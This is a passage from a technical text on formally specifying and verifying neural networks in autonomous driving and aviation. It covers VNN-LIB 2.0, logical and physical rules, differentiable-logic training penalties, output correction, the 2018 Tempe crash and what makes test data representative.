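To check this, a solver has to compare two runs of the same network. The standard language for writing properties is VNN-LIB, which the solver competition has used since its second year. Until recently, it could not express such a comparison directly. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 assumed one network with a single input and a single output, so users who needed two runs had to merge two copies into one larger model. Roy and colleagues object that the merged model is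 not the one that goes into service, and that merging prevents solvers from sharing bounds between the copies.

Version 2.0, which its developers announced on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025, lets a query declare a second network as equal to the first. The 2026 competition included a set of 50 monotonicity queries on 31 ACAS Xu networks, and its proposers supplied them only in version 2.0. The competition report does not yet describe these queries in detail, but a query about distance could look like this. The network f receives the inputs a in one copy and c in the other, where input 1 is the distance and output 1 is the score for "clear of conflict":

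a₁ < c₁
a₂ = c₂, a₃ = c₃, a₄ = c₄, a₅ = c₅
f(a)₁ < f(c)₁

The first two lines describe two copies of the same encounter, with the intruder further away in the second. The third line is the violation, a worse score for "clear of conflict" at the greater distance. If the solver finds no such pair within the permitted ranges, the network obeys the rule.

An expert still has to decide whether the rule should hold everywhere. For example, a designer who wants to avoid needless turns might accept an exception when two aircraft are so close that no turn can help. The solver would report it as a violation.

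The new version removes other restrictions as well:

- A query can compare two networks that have the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The competition included 50 queries of this kind for ACAS Xu.
- A network can have several inputs, for example an image and data about that image.
- A query can refer to values inside the network as well as to its inputs and outputs.
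- Users state the type of number that the solver should assume. Many solvers calculate with exact real numbers although the deployed network rounds its results, and in version 2.0 the user has to permit this explicitly.

Version 1.0 also made it awkward to relate an output to an input. One competition benchmark needed extra connections that carried the inputs through to the outputs, so that a property could include both.

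### Why the pedestrian detector has no such formula

The most important requirement for the detector is easy to write in English:

for every image x: if x shows a pedestrian, then the detector reports a pedestrian

The second half is easy to check, because the program only has to compare a score with a threshold. But nobody can write "x shows a pedestrian" as a formula over 360,960 pixels. Such a formula would itself be a perfect detector, so there would be no need for a neural network.

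This problem is called the specification gap, the difference between what people mean by safe behaviour and what they have written as a checkable property. The gap for ACAS Xu is small enough that experts can narrow it by adding properties, but they lack the terms to write the most important property for the detector.

TinyTaxiNet, a neural network for aircraft, lies between the two. It uses a camera image of a runway to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. These outputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can easily say how large an error is acceptable. But the input is an image, so *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) falls back on local robustness, which requires the outputs to stay close to the expected values for all images near a given one. This requirement relies on the expected values for that given image,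 so nobody has to define what a runway looks like.

Researchers do the same for object detectors. One competition benchmark uses a simplified version of the YOLO detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be verified holds if, after any small change to the pixels, the detector still marks the same object with at least one box, with enough confidence.

Such a proof covers very little of what happens on a road. In several of the competition's image benchmarks, each pixel may change by at most 1/255 to 8/255 of the full brightness range. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel sideways in front of a light road, a pixel at the edge of the coat may change from dark to light, by perhaps half the range. The proof then doesn't cover the new image.

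Another benchmark, MetaRoom, deals with camera movement directly, but its movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. A car at 70 km/h covers that distance in about half a millionth of a second. These proofs can rule out failures caused by faint sensor noise or slight tampering with the image, but they do not show that the detector finds pedestrians.

A detector can also easily be robust but useless. One that reports a pedestrian in every image is perfectly robust and meets the requirement above, but a car using it would brake constantly. Developers therefore also need to require that the detector report nobody when nobody is there, and this requirement is missing the same definition.

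### Finding human concepts inside the network

Concept analysis is an attempt to get the missing definition from the network itself. A developer chooses a concept that people use, such as "leg", and collects images with and without legs. The network processes each image, and the developer records the outputs z of one hidden layer, a layer between the input and the final output. The developer then fits a simple test that separates the two groups of images:

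w·z + b > 0 means "leg present"

Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If the test also works on new images, the layer contains information about legs, and w shows where to find it. After repeating this for heads and torsos, the developer can write a rule such as "if the layer registers a head above two legs, the detector must report a pedestrian". The developer can give such rules to a solver using VNN-LIB 2.0, because its queries can refer to a hidden layer.

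The test for legs is learned from examples, so it has its own error rate. It may respond to fence posts, or to the pavement that surrounded most of the legs in the sample images. A proof that starts from "leg present" therefore depends on an unproved test, which is the gap in introspection that Schwalbe and Schels identified.

The problem is worse when the network misses a pedestrian completely. If a person in dark clothes leaves no trace in the hidden layer, the test finds no legs and no head. The "if" half of the rule is then false, so the rule holds and the solver reports no violation. Concept analysis therefore can't be relied on to expose this failure, though it can expose a network that detects the parts of a person but doesn't use them to detect the person.

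### Replacing the camera with a generator

Another approach uses a generative model, a network that produces images from a few numbers, to give the detector physical inputs like those of ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a small camera image. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The solver treats the two as one network with five inputs. The requirement is that when the true distance lies in a narrow range, the estimate lies in a slightly wider one.

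With a suitable generator G, the requirement for the pedestrian detector would become:

for every distance d from 10 to 50 metres and every setting e of the surroundings: the detector reports a pedestrian in the image G(d, e)

This formula has no undefined terms, and solvers work well on networks with few inputs. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 queries about the distance to a vehicle, proving 8 and finding counterexamples to 12. A similar benchmark feeds generated runway images to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and several solvers settled all 60 of its queries.

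The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and four numbers cannot describe everything that might surround a vehicle. If the generator never produces a person in a wheelchair, the proof does not apply to people in wheelchairs. A generator trained on SMIRK's simulator images would probably have the same gaps as the simulator's catalogue, in which all the children are boys.

Counterexamples are also ambiguous, because a wrong distance estimate may be the second network's error or may result from the generator placing the vehicle incorrectly in the image. In the vehicle benchmark, the two networks were trained together, one to produce images and the other to judge them, so their agreement is weak evidence about how the second network would handle real camera images. To use such a proof in a safety argument, a developer would have to show that the generated images match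 what the camera will see, which is again a question about representative data.

### Rules about the outputs

Developers can also write rules about which outputs make sense together, without defining the image. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) did this in *ROAD-R* for ROAD, a driving dataset of 22 videos of about eight minutes each. Boxes mark the road users and traffic lights in each frame, and each box has labels from a list of 41 for agents, actions and locations.

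The researchers wrote 243 logical rules for these labels. Of these, 214 forbid a combination of two labels, such as a traffic light that is both red and green. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives two more in plain words: a motorbike cannot be a bus, and a traffic light cannot turn left. Some rules are longer, such as the rule that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Only about one in 440,000 possible combinations of labels obeys all the rules.

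Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that every human label in the dataset obeyed. They left out rules like "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because real people break them. They also dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the camera car and away from it at the same time. That rule is certainly true, but mistakes in the human labels violated it.

They then trained six video models in the usual way and counted how often their predictions broke the rules. A label counts as predicted if its score exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 0.1, more than 90% of predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9 the share reached 99%. More accurate models did not reliably break fewer rules.

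These percentages probably overstate how often the models contradicted themselves. A prediction with no labels breaks two rules, one that requires an agent and one that requires a location for every agent except traffic lights. Most predictions broke about two rules, so many violations at high thresholds may come from missing labels. But all six models also labelled some traffic lights as red and green at once.

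Adding the rules to the training did not significantly reduce the violations, but correcting the outputs afterwards removed all of them. For each prediction, a program searched for the set of label changes with the lowest total penalty that would satisfy every rule, which took at most about a millisecond. The accuracy of all six models fell slightly when the program changed as few labels as possible, but never fell when it preferred to change labels that the model often got wrong.

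A corrected output is consistent with the rules but can still be wrong. If a model labels a red light as both red and green, deleting "red" satisfies the rule but leaves the wrong label. The rules also apply only to the boxes a model outputs, so missing a pedestrian violates none of them.

### Rules about the car's movements

Other rules concern where the car may go. The best-known set is responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. It turns ideas such as "keep a safe distance" into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is:

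d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The symbols are:

- v and w are the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ is the time the rear car needs to respond
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b is the braking that the rear car will at least achieve
- c is the hardest braking that the front car might do

The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the braking distance of the front car. Suppose that both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 metres per second squared. Then:

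d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

If the front car could brake at no more than 6 m/s², the distance would fall to 32 metres. The formula is exact, but somebody has to choose these numbers, and the guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than the chosen limit. RSS also aims only to ensure that a car following it is never responsible for a crash, though others may still crash into it.

A simple program in the car can check these rules many times per second, so they need no solver. They work with any network because they use only positions, speeds and braking limits. But the car gets other road users' positions and speeds from its perception system, so if the detector misses a pedestrian, the program has no distance to put into the formula.

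### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system had computed, and its record shows that a missing requirement can matter even when the sensors work.

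The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system reported no faults. It classified moving objects as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other. It kept changing its classification of her, and with it her predicted path.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
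| 3.9 | vehicle | straight on in the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | straight on in the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions each time the object's classification changed. It had recorded the positions of a woman walking steadily across the road, but it did not combine them into a path.

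The design also contained an assumption about where people walk, since the system gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal, such as reaching the other side. In Tempe, the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and signs directed people to it. Fortune (2019) quoted an earlier NTSB report as saying that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the final report, however, the system could use a person's speed to predict that they would cross away from a crosswalk, if it classified them as a pedestrian throughout. It never classified the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian.

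A rule about jaywalking might therefore not have saved her. It would have been more useful to require the system to keep an object's past movement when its classification changes. Engineers can write this requirement as a formula because it concerns positions over time rather than pixels. If an object is y metres from the car's lane and moves towards it at u metres per second, it will reach the lane in y/u seconds, whatever the object is.

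There was still time to act on such a prediction. When the system first classified the woman as a bicycle, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact. Braking within the system's limits would have stopped it in about 42 metres.

The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid the crash. It then suppressed braking for one second, as its designers intended, because they were worried about false alarms, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. After that second, the system only began to slow the car gradually, because its design did not allow hard braking merely to make a crash less severe. The car was still travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

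The NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, not the missing requirement. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its oversight of operators.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassifies the object, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a crash less severe. According to Fortune, the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber's engineers already knew the details of that crash, so the result doesn't show how the software would handle an unusual crossing they had not studied.

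## Building expert knowledge into the model

Uber built what it learned from the Tempe crash into its object-tracking software. Developers can also build knowledge into the neural network itself by changing the training data, the loss (the number that training reduces) or the architecture, or by adding a final step that corrects the outputs. Laura von Rueden and colleagues organised their survey *Informed Machine Learning* (2021) around much the same four options, and Julian Wörmann and colleagues reviewed such methods for automated driving in 2022.

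| Route | What developers do | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add examples or counterexamples | A tendency to obey the rule |
| Loss | Add a penalty for breaking the rule | A tendency to obey the rule |
| Architecture | Restrict the weights or connections | A guarantee, for a few kinds of rule |
| Output correction | Replace outputs that break the rule | A guarantee that the outputs obey the rule, though they may still be wrong |

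A guarantee holds for every input. A tendency is worth only as much as the tests or proofs that developers carry out after training.

The simplest way to build expert knowledge into a model is to add training data. For example, a developer worried about people who have fallen in the road can add images of them. Developers can also use an attack to find examples, which is called adversarial training. For each training image, the attack searches for the small change that raises the loss most, and the training program then adjusts the weights to make the model handle the changed image correctly. Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because it uses a finite number of examples and the attack may miss the worst one.

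### Turning a rule into a penalty

Training adjusts a model's weights according to how the loss changes when an output changes slightly. A logical rule is either true or false, so it doesn't show whether a small change brings the output closer to obeying it. Developers therefore translate the rule into a penalty that shrinks gradually as the outputs come closer to obeying the rule.

Take the rule "if there is a pedestrian, the road is not empty". Suppose that the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 and "empty road" a probability of 0.4. The translation goes as follows:

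- Rewrite "if A then B" as "not A, or B". The rule becomes "not pedestrian, or not empty road".
- Replace the labels with their probabilities, P = 0.9 and E = 0.4.
- Replace "not" with subtraction from 1, which gives 0.1 and 0.6.
- Replace "or" with a formula that combines these two numbers into a degree of truth. The penalty is 1 minus that degree.

Fuzzy logics, in which a statement can be partly true, offer several formulas for "or", and *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* compares three. Suppose two statements have truth values of 0.1 and 0.6, and the penalty is 1 minus the truth value of "one or the other". Gödel logic takes the larger value, 0.6, so the penalty is 0.4. Łukasiewicz logic adds the values, up to a maximum of 1, which gives 0.7 and a penalty of 0.3. Product logic gives 1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.6) = 0.64 and a penalty of 0.36.

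Semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues proposed in 2018, treats each label as an independent random draw. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the labels obey the rule. Here that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64, so the penalty is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45.

DL2, short for Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics, is built around comparisons between numbers. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) sets out its translation: "a ≤ b" becomes max(a − b, 0), "and" becomes a sum, and "or" becomes a product. If a label counts as predicted when its probability exceeds 0.5, the rule is "P ≤ 0.5 or E ≤ 0.5", and the penalty is

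max(0.9 − 0.5, 0) × max(0.4 − 0.5, 0) = 0.4 × 0 = 0

It is zero because the output already obeys the rule at that threshold.

The last two columns of this table give the slopes, meaning how fast the penalty rises with each probability.

| Method | Penalty | Value | Slope in P | Slope in E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(P, E) | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(P + E − 1, 0) | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
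| Product | P × E | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Semantic loss | −ln(1 − P × E) | 0.45 | 0.63 | 1.41 |
| DL2 | max(P − 0.5, 0) × max(E − 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slopes of the penalties matter more than their sizes, because the developer multiplies the penalty by a weight before adding it to the ordinary loss. With Gödel logic, training lowers only the "empty road" probability. With Łukasiewicz logic it lowers both probabilities equally, and with DL2 it changes neither. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) reports that with a badly chosen weight, a logic that should do poorly in theory can outperform one that should do well.

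### Rule violations before and after training

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) combines penalties with counterexamples. For each training example, an attack searched for the permitted input with the largest penalty, and training then reduced that penalty. The method was tested on a small network that steers a gliding drone along a straight path by shifting its centre of mass. The table shows the results with DL2. "Obeyed" means the share of test cases in which an attack found no violation.

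| Rule | Obeyed before | Obeyed after | Increase in steering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the path: pitch down | 34% | 98% | 1.8 times |
| Close to the path at a suitable angle: steer moderately | 0% | 95% | 2.9 times |
| Just above the path, fast and pitching down quickly: pitch up | 0% | 95% | 3.4 times |
| Close to the path: change the output by at most 0.3 times the change in the input | 0% | 72% | 5.1 times |

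The rules had a large effect, but the drone controller became less accurate at its main task. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.0% with DL2 and to 86.3% with a fuzzy logic, although both networks resisted about 92% of attacks. Flinkow and colleagues caution that such methods offer "(almost) no formal guarantees".

In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) later tested that caution with a solver. They trained small image classifiers with different logics, five times each, and attacked the finished networks. They then gave the solver, Marabou, 30 seconds per image to prove or refute the rule. One rule was local robustness for handwritten digits. Another, for photographs of dice, required the network to report exactly one of any two opposite faces as visible.

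| Training | Digits: survived attack | Digits: proved | Dice: survived attack | Dice: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0% | 0% | 26% | 6% |
| DL2 | 70% | 10% | 90% | 3% |
| Four fuzzy logics | 92–95% | 0% | 86–92% | 3–6% |
| Signal temporal logic | 69% | 0% | 42% | 11% |
| Quantitative linear logic | 68% | 46% | 52% | 15% |

The fuzzy logics appear to do best when tested by attack but worst when tested by formal verification. On the digits, Marabou left fewer than 1% of their cases undecided, so it must have found counterexamples for nearly all the images, including those on which the attack had failed. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that the attack misses counterexamples because the penalty in DL2 and the fuzzy logics is flat once an output obeys the rule. An attack that follows the penalty's slope then has no direction in which to search for a nearby violation. The same weakness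 affects training, which relies on the attack for counterexamples.

Quantitative linear logic is their own proposal. It measures how badly an output breaks a rule on a scale from minus infinity to plus infinity, on which negative numbers mean that the rule holds with room to spare. Two scores a and b joined by "and" become

(1/p) × ln(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ)

As p grows, this approaches the larger of a and b, which is the worse violation. Unlike a plain maximum, it has a slope in both a and b, so training can work on every part of a rule at once.

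On the digits, the new logic proved far more cases than the alternatives, but its score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. On the dice, 15% is low because every photograph of a die obeys the rule. Results were much better for a rule that separates clothing from footwear. Adding that rule raised the share of proved cases from 19% to 87% and lowered accuracy by about two points. These networks are tiny compared with a pedestrian detector, and the researchers call their experiments purely demonstrative.

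In the ROAD experiments, which used real driving video, penalties did not significantly reduce violations, but they raised accuracy when labels were scarce. With 20% of the labelled data, *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* reports that Gödel logic increased average precision from 26.8% to 30.8%. With all the data, the same logic lowered it from 33.4% to 32.2%. The researchers picked the best training epoch on the same validation data they used for scoring, so the figures may be slightly too high. A penalty may be useful in a project with few labels, but an assessor could not accept it as evidence that the network obeys the rule.

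### Guarantees from the architecture

Some rules hold automatically if the developer restricts the weights. If every weight in a ReLU network is zero or positive, raising an input cannot lower any unit in the layers that follow, so the output cannot fall. If the output should never rise with an input, the developer reverses the sign of that input. This would guarantee, without a solver, the ACAS Xu rule that a more distant intruder never worsens the score for "clear of conflict".

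The restriction has a price. As *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains, the usual units are convex, so their graphs bend only upwards, and adding them with positive weights gives another graph that bends only upwards. Such a network cannot fit a quantity that rises and then levels off. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that alternating two kinds of unit removes this limit. One kind is flat on the left, like ReLU, and the other is flat on the right, such as

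1 − ReLU(1 − z)

which rises until z = 1 and then stays at 1. Networks that alternate them can approximate any monotonic function. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) gives another design with proofs that it is monotonic and that it can approximate the functions it needs to learn.

These guarantees are of little use for the pedestrian detector. The rule that thicker fog never makes a person easier to see is monotonic, but fog thickness is not one of the network's inputs.

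Convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, builds in the knowledge that an object such as a pedestrian looks much the same on the left of an image as on the right. The network applies the same small set of weights at every position, so when the image shifts, the layer's output shifts with it. Many networks then keep only every second number to save computation, which can break this guarantee. For example, suppose a filter subtracts each pixel from the next. The row 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 gives 0, 5, 0, 0, and shifting the row one pixel to the right gives 0, 0, 5, 0. Keeping every second number leaves 0, 0 from the original row and 0, 5 from the shifted one, so the edge disappears only from the original. Similar problems occur at the borders of the image.

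A developer can also limit how steeply the outputs change. A network has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The constants of successive layers multiply, so if every layer has a constant of 1, the network's constant is at most 1. Such a bound directly guarantees local robustness. If each score changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, and the "pedestrian" score leads by m, no input change smaller than m/(2L) can alter the decision. With m = 0.6 and L = 1, that distance is 0.3.

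But a distant pedestrian may change only a few pixels, and a network with a small L has to give similar scores to the images with and without that person. The drone controller's steering error rose fivefold when training penalised steep changes, and that method did not even guarantee that the network would stay within the limit.

### Correcting the outputs

Output correction works for a wider range of rules. For a rule that is a linear inequality, the correction is a projection, which replaces a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one. Suppose the probabilities of "pedestrian" and "empty road" must add up to at most 1. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.4 exceed this limit by 0.3, so the projection subtracts 0.15 from each and returns 0.75 and 0.25.

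*HardNet* (2024) proves that a network with a layer that enforces rules on its output can still approximate any function that obeys those rules. *CAffNet* (2026) extends the guarantee to any number of linear rules, including redundant ones. In both, the rules can depend on the input. There is generally no formula for enforcing nonlinear rules, so *HardNet* has to run an optimisation program for them.

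Logical rules need another method, because a label is either present or absent. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) fixes the labels one at a time, each time choosing the highest-scoring value that the rules still permit. Before the network is used, a program finds early choices that would leave a later label with no permitted value and adds rules that forbid them.

They tested the layer on maps from the computer game *Warcraft II*. The network had to mark the minimum-weight path from one corner to the opposite one, and a path was valid if it was connected and reached the goal. These are the results for maps of 30 by 30 squares.

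| Layer used in training | Layer used afterwards | Valid paths | Cheapest paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| yes | no | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| no | yes | 100% | 11.5% |
| yes | yes | 100% | 12.1% |

Training with the layer taught the network very little about the rule, since only 9.4% of its paths were valid once the researchers removed the layer. Nearly all the benefit came from the correction, which also works on a network that someone else has trained. Yet almost 88% of the corrected paths did not have the lowest cost.

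The main drawback is the preparation time, which grows exponentially with how closely the rules depend on one another. Konathala and colleagues could handle these maps, while the three other exact methods they tried ran out of time. A large set of traffic rules that all refer to one another could still take too long to prepare.

The same idea can apply to a car's driving commands. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) added a guard to a trained driving network without retraining it. The guard limits the throttle, brake and steering using five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and fast turns. If a command breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest one that does not. In simulated rare scenes, the success rate rose by 15% and safety-critical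 collisions fell by up to 53%. Engineers can trace each intervention to the rule that caused it, which is useful in a safety argument.

Like RSS, the guard's pedestrian rule does nothing about a pedestrian the network has missed. The obstacle rule partly makes up for this because it also uses radar to look for any solid object on the planned path, so it could stop the vehicle for a person the camera had failed to classify.

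### Unfamiliar inputs

A guarantee built into the architecture or an output layer also holds for unfamiliar inputs, because it doesn't depend on the training data, but the network's accuracy can still fall on them. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) took a detector trained on video from Oxford and tested it on video from other cities. On one of its two accuracy measures, the score for finding road users fell from 24% in Oxford to 5% in San Francisco and 1% in Phoenix. An output layer would keep the labels in Phoenix consistent with one another, but most of the detections would still be wrong.

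The evidence on how penalties perform on unfamiliar inputs is thin. The digit and dice experiments tested for violations close to ordinary test images, and *ROAD-Waymo* compared accuracy between cities, not violations. There is little reason to expect a penalty to work better far from the training data than near it. However, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues report that the driving guard nearly halved the loss of driving competence in unfamiliar scenes.

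### Wrong rules and empty obedience

Experts can write rules that are wrong or incomplete. In ROAD, for example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. If a dog crosses, an output layer that enforces this rule has to label the dog as a pedestrian or cyclist, or remove the label "crossing", even if the network recognised the situation correctly. A penalty for breaking the rule is safer in this respect, because enough contrary training examples can outweigh it.

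Giunchiglia and colleagues reply that nobody expects a first set of requirements to be complete. Software engineers revise theirs with the people who will use the system, and developers can do the same with rules. Writing 243 rules also took negligible effort compared with labelling the videos, and developers can use the rules to find mistakes in the labels. Their answer is reasonable for rules that people can review, but it does not protect against a case that nobody thought of.

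A network can also obey a rule vacuously. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes how a model can satisfy "if P then Q" by always reporting that P is false. This would be dangerous in the pedestrian example. Suppose a person is hard to see, so the network assigns a probability of 0.4 to "pedestrian" and 0.9 to "empty road". The Gödel penalty then has a slope only with respect to the "pedestrian" probability, so training reduces the contradiction by making the network less likely to report the person.

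The ordinary loss counteracts this wherever a human has labelled the pedestrian, but nothing counteracts it on unlabelled images, where some developers also apply penalties. Developers therefore need to measure the miss rate as well as the violations.

Output correction can cause the same harm. If "pedestrian" has a probability of 0.6 and "empty road" has 0.9, the projection described above returns 0.35 and 0.65. The result obeys the rule, but with a threshold of 0.5 the car no longer reports a pedestrian the network had detected. A developer can avoid this by having the correction lower only the "empty road" probability, which gives 0.6 and 0.4, but the car will then brake more often when no pedestrian is present. Choosing between these errors is a safety decision that the rule does not settle.

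A model can also follow an expert rule while misidentifying the things the rule refers to, which is harder to notice. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that learns when to stop from the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop". If nobody labels the pedestrians and lights separately, the network can report a red light whenever it sees either one. The car still stops every time, so neither the rule nor the stopping decisions reveal the mistake. But if an exception is added that lets the car pass a red light in an emergency when no pedestrian is in the road, the car can drive on with a person in front of it, because the network reports the person as a red light.

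Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces these shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. "Pedestrian" and "red light" have the same role in the stopping rule, so the rule still holds if the network confuses them. Developers can add rules that treat the two differently, train the network on several tasks at once, or label the concepts directly. Labelling is the most obvious remedy, but it is expensive, and Marconato and colleagues consider finding a cheaper remedy that works an open problem. They also point out that shortcuts undermine formal proofs. A solver might prove that the car always stops when the network reports a pedestrian, even though the network reports some pedestrians as red lights.

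## What it means for data to be representative

The ROAD detector lost most of its accuracy when it was moved from Oxford to Phoenix, and no test on Oxford video would have predicted the drop. Before a developer can use a test result in a safety argument, someone has to show that the test data are representative of the conditions of use. "Representative" has several meanings, and a dataset can meet one without meeting another.

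Statisticians have argued about what "representative" means since 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær proposed studying a country from a sample instead of counting everybody. *A prediction approach to representative sampling* (Thomsen and Zhang, 2023) describes one of his surveys. Kiær selected 128 counties and 23 towns, then men of certain ages, then those whose names began with certain letters. He compared the results with the census to check that his sample was a miniature of the population, the whole group it stands for. For a pedestrian detector, the population is every image its camera will record in service.

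### Six uses of one word

In 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on how people use the word. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, list six uses from the early papers:

- praise for the data, with no argument behind it
- the absence of selective forces, so that nothing favoured some cases over others
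- a miniature, with the same proportions as the population
- a typical or ideal example
- coverage of the population's variety
- a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer describes later

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reduce these to three concepts that a developer can measure. A reflection is a sample with the same proportions as the population. Coverage means that the sample contains the population's variety. Representatives are typical examples of each group.

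Typical examples are the least useful for safety, because a detector will probably find the typical pedestrian, an upright adult in good light. Choosing typical examples can also leave out whole groups. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. Its researchers wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but left Muncie's Black residents out of the results.

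Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also examined 140 papers that introduced datasets at two AI conferences in 2021. At ICCV, a computer vision conference, 84% of the papers appealed to coverage and 31% to the idea of a miniature, compared with 61% and 14% at NeurIPS. Twelve of the 140 papers claimed that their data were representative without giving a reason. So when the makers of an image dataset call it representative, they often mean that it is varied, which is not enough to calculate a failure rate.

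### Three definitions

Suppose a developer divides the conditions of use into kinds, such as clear and foggy weather. Kind k makes up a share pₖ of the images in service and sₖ of the images in the dataset.

- A dataset matches the frequencies of use if sₖ = pₖ for every kind.
- A dataset covers the conditions of use if sₖ > 0 for every relevant kind. In practice, a developer would ask for a minimum number of images of each.
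- A dataset is good enough for a stated estimate if the developer can calculate from it a range that contains the true value with a stated reliability.

The definition by estimate goes back to Neyman (1934), whose paper persuaded most statisticians to prefer random samples. Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method rather than the sample. A method is representative if the ranges calculated from its samples miss the true value no more often than a preset limit, such as 5% of the time, whatever the population looks like.

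A method can be representative in Neyman's sense and still produce a sample that is a poor miniature of the population. The course notes *Statistics and language* point out that five values drawn at random from a symmetric distribution will all lie above the average once in 32 tries.

The definition also allows a sample whose proportions differ from the population's. Chasalow and Levy explain that units need not have equal chances of selection, as long as the statistician knows those chances and can weight by them. But under this definition, a sample is always representative for a particular estimate. Ten thousand randomly chosen images might be enough to estimate a detector's average error rate and still include only two people in wheelchairs, far too few to estimate the error rate for wheelchair users.

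### The same detector in more fog

A simple example shows why frequencies matter. A detector errs on 0.1% of clear frames (single video images) and 3% of foggy ones. If a share f of the frames is foggy, its overall error rate is

error = (1 − f) × 0.1% + f × 3%

The developer's test set contains 2% fog, so the test gives

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 3% = 0.158%

The car then goes into service in a region where 10% of frames are foggy:

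0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 3% = 0.39%

The detector now makes about two and a half times as many errors as the test predicted, though nobody has changed it. The test measured its error rate correctly in both kinds of weather, but the test set contained them in the wrong proportions.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure this kind of mismatch with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two sets have no kind of case in common. Here it is

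½ × (|0.98 − 0.90| + |0.02 − 0.10|) = 0.08

The detector's two error rates differ by 2.9 percentage points, and 0.08 × 2.9 = 0.232, the gap in percentage points between 0.158% and 0.39%. With more than two kinds of condition, multiplying the mismatch by the difference between the highest and lowest error rates gives an upper limit on the gap. A mismatch therefore does harm only where error rates differ, so the wrong share of fog would not matter if fog did not affect the detector's error rate.

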